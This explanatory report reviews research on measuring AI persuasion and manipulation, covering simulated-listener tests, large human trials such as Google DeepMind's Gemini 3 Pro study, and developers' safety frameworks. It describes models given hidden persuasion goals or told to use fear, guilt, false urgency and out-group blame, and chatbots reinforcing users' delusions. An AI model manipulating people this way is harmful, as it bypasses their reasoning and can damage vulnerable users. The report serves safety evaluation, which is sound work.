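A developer can test persuasion in conversation without human participants by having one model try to persuade another. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) bases such a test on Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory of how a sender can influence a rational receiver by choosing which information to reveal.

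Suppose a voter thinks a scheme has a 30 per cent chance of working and will support it only if that chance is at least 50 per cent. An adviser commits to a pilot study that always reports success if the scheme works, and reports success three times in seven if it doesn't. The pilot will report success 60 per cent of the time (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7). When it does, the voter should raise the chance to 50 per cent (0.3 ÷ 0.6) and support the scheme. The adviser wins support twice as often as with a pilot that was always right, even though the voter knows exactly how the pilot works.

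The theory measures persuasion by the sender's gain, v(μ) − v(μ₀), where μ₀ and μ are the receiver's beliefs before and after the attempt, and v is the sender's expected payoff at each belief. For the payoff, Cheng and You used the receiver's position on a seven-point scale from strong opposition to strong support. They tested models on 475 claims, with Llama-3.1-8B as the receiver. The most persuasive model, DeepSeek-R1, gained 0.23 points with a single message and 1.27 points over three rounds.

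The fivefold increase is weaker evidence that interaction matters than it looks, because it depends on the listener. When Cheng and You used Qwen2.5-7B as the listener instead of Llama, DeepSeek-R1 gained 0.71 points with one message and 1.06 over three rounds. With Mistral-7B, it gained 1.48 and 1.81. Three rounds therefore multiplied the gain by 5.5 with Llama, 1.5 with Qwen and 1.2 with Mistral. The extra rounds also gave the persuader more room for arguments, so even the increase with Llama can't be credited to responsiveness alone.

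These listeners don't behave like the receiver in the theory. The voter's average belief never moves, because a 60 per cent chance of ending at 50 and a 40 per cent chance of ending at zero average out at 30. If a listener's stance rises and falls with its belief, a rational listener with well-calibrated beliefs should not drift towards the persuader over hundreds of claims, but all three models did. Cheng and You accept that language models are not perfectly rational. They had 45 people check 149 of the conversations, and most of the listener's changes of mind were judged reasonable, but this doesn't show that people would change their minds in the same way.

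The difference matters more if a developer trains a model on such a test. Cheng and You rewarded a small model for persuading Llama, and the small model's average gain over three rounds rose from 0.21 to 0.38. It also became more persuasive to the other two listeners, so it had learned more than Llama's quirks, though it may have learned quirks that language models share.

### Whether simulated listeners react like people

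In many tests, the listening model plays a particular person, and the result depends heavily on how the researchers set up that role. *A Thousand Faces* (2026) tested DeepSeek's ability to persuade simulated listeners from four benchmarks. With the simplest instructions, it succeeded 78 to 99 per cent of the time on three existing benchmarks and 20 per cent on a new one, whose listeners had past experiences to draw on. Each benchmark has its own rules for success, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a developer could honestly report a high or low success rate for the same model, depending on which benchmark it used.

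Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, checked simulated listeners against real ones. They had 391 people in the UK rate their views on three topics, such as weight-loss drugs, before and after reading three Reddit comments. Six models then simulated each person using their age, personality and other details. All six failed when they weren't also given the person's actual starting view. When they were, five of the six showed no clear lean in either direction on average, though they missed individual answers by 0.64 to 0.82 points on a five-point scale.

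The models' positions also shifted too often and by too little, while people tended either to keep their position or to change it a lot. This is a serious fault in a safety test because a simulation can get the average right and still miss the few people who change dramatically, and they may be the ones at risk.

Pohl and colleagues tested reactions to fixed comments. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) is the closest check for conversations. People talked with GPT-5 and rated their belief after each of its messages. About half barely changed their ratings, while the rest changed theirs a lot early on and then went part of the way back.

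Moore and colleagues tested a deliberately bad persuader on simulated listeners. It repeated that the proposition was true, or false, without giving any arguments. Ordinary language models playing the listener shifted more in response to this persuader than to GPT-5. In one case, the listener ended at 3 on a 100-point scale after GPT-5's arguments and at 92 after repetition. When five leading models competed against the repeater, it came first with one type of simulated listener and second with another. A developer using either test would conclude that repeating a sentence works better than most of the best models' arguments.

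The repeater came last when Moore and colleagues used a third type of listener, which keeps track of several connected beliefs and updates each one by a fixed rule. Another model rated this listener's conversations as human-like as real ones. But its final beliefs were only slightly closer to those of matching people than the ordinary simulations' were, with an average error of 0.143 compared with 0.145. The researchers could make this comparison on only one topic.

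Simulated listeners are good for finding out what a model will say, especially in situations too dangerous for volunteers. They are a poor guide to how much a real person's views would change, and an even poorer guide to how much more a conversation would change them than a static message.

### Live trials, and how to prompt the persuader

Trials with people avoid these problems, but they are slow and expensive, and their results can still be misleading. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that the ranking of four models depended on their instructions. GPT-4.1 came second when simply told to persuade, raising support by 17.1 percentage points, but came last when told to rely on information, raising it by 12.7 points. The instruction to rely on information slightly improved the other three models' results. If a developer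 tries only one prompt, a low score may mean that the model is not very persuasive or that the prompt didn't suit it.

The comparison group matters just as much, as Google DeepMind's evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro shows. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. A third of the participants read flip cards with arguments or reviews that favoured one side. The rest talked with the model for at least five turns. In one chat group, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as turning the person against a policy, but told it not to deceive them or invent facts. In the other, they told it to use manipulative techniques.

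The experiments covered three subjects. In public policy, participants gave their view on a proposal, such as letting police use live facial recognition, and could then sign a petition or give up part of a bonus to support a campaign group. In finance, they divided an imaginary $1,000 (or the local equivalent) between a safe fund and a risky one, and could stake a small real bonus on their choice. In health, they chose between two food supplements and could trade some of their bonus for a trial supply. The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and told participants so afterwards.

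Akbulut and colleagues counted a belief as strengthened if the person moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, and as switched if they crossed the midpoint to the side the model or cards favoured. The table converts their counts into percentages.

| Subject and outcome | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened belief | 47 | 55 | 56 |
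| Policy: switched sides | 31 | 46 | 49 |
| Policy: signed the petition | 34 | 39 | 40 |
| Policy: donated | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Finance: strengthened preference | 17 | 42 | 49 |
| Finance: switched funds | 35 | 62 | 65 |
| Finance: asked to see an adviser | 17 | 19 | 20 |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 52 | 60 | 62 |
| Health: strengthened preference | 58 | 50 | 59 |
| Health: switched supplements | 46 | 41 | 55 |
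| Health: asked to see an adviser | 20 | 21 | 21 |
| Health: paid for a trial supply | 10 | 10 | 11 |

The AI clearly outperformed the cards on three of the four outcomes in policy and three of the four in finance. In health, it clearly outperformed them only at getting people to switch, and only when told to manipulate. Without that instruction, it strengthened fewer people's preferences than the cards did.

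In Akbulut and colleagues' study, the AI strengthened 42 to 49 per cent of preferences in finance and 50 to 59 per cent in health. The cards worked on only 17 per cent of people in finance but 58 per cent in health, so the manipulative AI's odds ratio against the cards was 4.76 in finance and 1.04 in health. Akbulut and colleagues describe the AI as most effective in finance and least effective in health, but for strengthened preferences that difference comes from the cards. They suggest that people found the health cards, which contained reviews supposedly from focus groups, more appealing than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards.

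The trial can show whether a chatbot outdoes a particular set of cards, but not whether interactivity made the difference, because the conversations and cards also differed in length, content and apparent source. A group that saw nothing would have shown the effect of the cards themselves, and a stronger set of finance cards might have removed much of the AI's lead.

Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two. But these comparisons pooled people who chatted with the AI and people who read cards, so they show that people in some countries changed their minds or committed money more readily. They don't show that the AI had a larger advantage in those countries.

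### How often a model manipulates, and whether it works

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish propensity (how often a model uses manipulative techniques) from efficacy (how much it changes people). They define manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. On this view, manipulation wrongs the person even when it fails, so propensity matters as well as efficacy.

In the policy conversations, the researchers used another model to check replies for eight techniques, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency and blaming an out-group. It found at least one in 30.3 per cent of replies when the researchers had asked for manipulation and in 8.8 per cent when they had not. At the 8.8 per cent rate, 37 per cent of five-reply conversations would contain at least one technique if the techniques were spread at random (1 − 0.912⁵). They probably cluster, which would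 make the share lower.

These rates are rough, because the model that counted the techniques judged about 95 per cent of clear examples correctly but agreed with two human raters on only 57 per cent of a harder set. When models simulated the users, the rates were 64.5 and 22.3 per cent, more than twice as high as with people.

The model used manipulative techniques more than three times as often when asked to, but it was not clearly more successful in the policy experiments. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in belief, and attacks on an out-group with more. A model may appeal to fear because someone is already resisting, so this doesn't show that fear backfires.

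The evidence that propensity and efficacy are separate is weaker outside politics. In health, and for one outcome in finance, the AI told to manipulate did better than the other. Akbulut and colleagues counted techniques only in the policy conversations, so nobody knows whether manipulation caused those gains. For now, developers can't infer how persuasive a model is from how often it manipulates.

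### Changing opinions and getting people to act

Most persuasion experiments end by asking people to rate their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such ratings predict behaviour. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, AI models argued for one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. People counted as signing only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. The share who signed was higher than among people who had chatted about something neutral, by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second.

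The AI versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Concentrating on information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of the eight at getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and combining all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

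The correlations are less conclusive than they sound. With 15 points, a correlation of 0.05 has a confidence interval from about −0.5 to 0.5, and with eight points the interval is wider. The strategies also produced fairly similar numbers of signatures, so chance differences could hide a real relationship. The stronger evidence is that opinions changed mainly among people who didn't already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from supporters, who may not need a new argument to sign.

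This limits what we can conclude from the earlier comparisons of conversation and text, which mostly measured opinions. A text might match a chat at changing minds and still do worse at getting someone to fill in a form, because a chatbot can ask when they will do it and wait for an answer. Hackenburg and colleagues had no group that read a text, so this is a guess. Signing a petition is also a small commitment, and people who sign one after seven minutes of paid conversation may not change how they vote or look after their health.

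### What developers and regulators treat as dangerous

OpenAI once treated persuasion as one of the main dangers of its models. Its first safety framework, published in beta in late 2023, listed persuasion as one of four risks to track, along with cybersecurity, weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, and models acting autonomously. According to Fortune (2025), the company had promised not to release any model above "medium" risk. It had rated GPT-4o medium for persuasion.

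The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion and reduced the tracked categories to three. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a danger now counts only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing another version.

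This is partly reasonable, because a shift in political opinion that mostly fades within months is neither immediate nor irreversible in the way a biological attack is, and a ban on campaigning targets the people most likely to exploit a persuasive model. But these criteria fit sudden disasters better than harm that builds up over weeks of conversation. Restrictions on customers also don't stop a model from strengthening a user's delusion when no customer has asked it to. And without a test before each release, OpenAI might not notice that a new model was much more persuasive than the last.

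Google moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework. The threshold covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts", as quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Google DeepMind (2026) called the threshold exploratory in March 2026. The company kept the category in version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026. A review of that version, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, objects that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

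The definition does not say how large a "substantial" change is or what it should be compared with. The choice of baseline matters because, in Google's own results, the same model looks very persuasive or hardly persuasive depending on the cards it is compared with. A usable threshold would specify the baseline, the outcome and the delay before measuring it. For example, if a model's advantage over the best available text exceeded 5 points after a month, the developer might have to investigate.

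The EU's AI Act bans systems that use subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues say that the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI also defines manipulation mainly by its outcomes. Focusing on outcomes makes sense for a law, which should not punish a company for a clumsy phrase that affected nobody. But this standard is harder to apply before release, when a developer can observe what a model says but not how it will affect users. The policy experiments suggest that propensity does not predict efficacy, so developers can't use it as a substitute.

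Companies report some of this testing in the documents they publish with new models. Google included early results from its manipulation experiments in the model card for Gemini 3 Pro, and Akbulut and colleagues note that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have also referred to manipulation or related ideas in public documents. Readers still can't compare models from different companies, because the companies have no common test.

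### An experiment that would isolate interactivity

A common test could also settle how much conversation itself contributes. Everybody would first rate a claim from 0 to 100 and write down their main reason. Researchers would then vary three things independently:

- **Format:** a chat or a text.
- **Tailoring:** the model either sees the person's reason before it starts or doesn't.
- **Length:** chats and texts either have equal length or keep their usual lengths, with a 200-word text and a chat that lasts as long as the person likes.

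This gives eight groups. To equalise length, the researchers could pick a finished chat at random for each reader and have the same model write a text that matches its word count and number of factual claims. They would also need to keep reply speed constant, since the debater experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* changed speed and length together.

A ninth group would have a scripted chat. The model would present prepared points one at a time, and the person would type a response to each, but the next point would be the same whatever they typed. This group would take turns and put their thoughts into words without getting replies to what they wrote. A tenth group would chat about something unrelated.

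The explanations in this report predict different results. If conversation works by delivering more argument, the chat should be more persuasive than the text at their usual lengths, but not at equal length. If it works by finding out what bothers someone, the chat should beat the general text but not the tailored one. If answering each new objection matters in itself, the chat should beat both the tailored text and the scripted chat, even at equal length.

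The number of people needed in each group, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the ratings and δ is the difference to detect. With a standard deviation of 25, detecting 3 points takes about 1,090 people per group, or 10,900 in all. The same numbers would reveal whether the chat's advantage is 3 points larger at the usual lengths than at equal length, because that comparison can combine the tailored and general versions. Detecting 0.43 points, the average gain from personalisation in Hackenburg and colleagues' earlier experiments, would take about 53,000 people per group.

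Adjusting for people's starting ratings reduces the number of participants needed, because much of the variation in final ratings comes from where people began. If the correlation between the two ratings is r, the required number is multiplied by 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.8, detecting a difference of 3 points would take about 390 people per group, and detecting one of 0.43 points would take about 19,000.

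A follow-up a month later increases the required sample size again. If only 40 per cent of each effect survives, a 3-point gap shrinks to 1.2 points, and detecting it takes 6.25 times as many people, or about 2,450 per group after the adjustment. Some people won't return, so the researchers would have to recruit more and check whether the groups lose different types of people. They should also measure an action, such as signing a petition. If 30 per cent of readers sign and 35 per cent of people who chat do, detecting the difference takes about 1,370 people per group.

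The experiment should include both a topic with a few common objections, such as genetically modified food, and one where people's reasons vary widely, such as conspiracy theories. It should also use at least two prompts for the persuader, because the prompt changed GPT-4.1's result so much. The experiment would include only people who had agreed to take part, so a separate trial would have to offer people a chat or a text to read and count how many accept.

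### Harms that researchers cannot cause on purpose

No ethics board should approve an experiment that assigns suicidal people to an encouraging chatbot or people with paranoia to an agreeable one. Akbulut and colleagues avoided real harm by inventing their funds and supplements, so their results concern small sums of money and mild preferences. Excluding vulnerable people makes an experiment safer but leaves out the people the worst conversations would affect most. They may also react differently, not just more strongly, so researchers can't estimate the effect on them by scaling up the average effect on healthy volunteers.

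Tests of what the model says can cover part of the gap. Researchers can write long conversations with clinicians' help, have a model play a person who is becoming more delusional or desperate, and check whether the chatbot detects the change. Like the tests of replies to suicidal users, this measures only propensity. The simulated user should follow real chat logs that people have agreed to share, because a model that improvises may provoke more manipulation than a person would, as happened in Google's tests.

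A company could also test for a suspected harm by removing it. Suppose it has built a version of its chatbot that agrees with users less, but doesn't know whether the change helps. It could give this version to a random half of consenting users for a month and leave the rest with the existing one, then compare the two groups' sleep, contact with friends and confidence in beliefs they had mentioned at the start. If the new version helped, the company would have learned that the existing one was worse for users, without making anyone's chatbot more dangerous. An independent board would need the power to stop the trial early and give everyone the better version.

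This wouldn't be acceptable for a fault the company already knows is dangerous, because half of the users would have to wait for the repair. The company should correct such a fault for everyone immediately. If the correction reached different countries or devices on different days for technical reasons, researchers could still learn something by comparing users who had received it with similar users who had not, as long as nobody had delayed it for the study.
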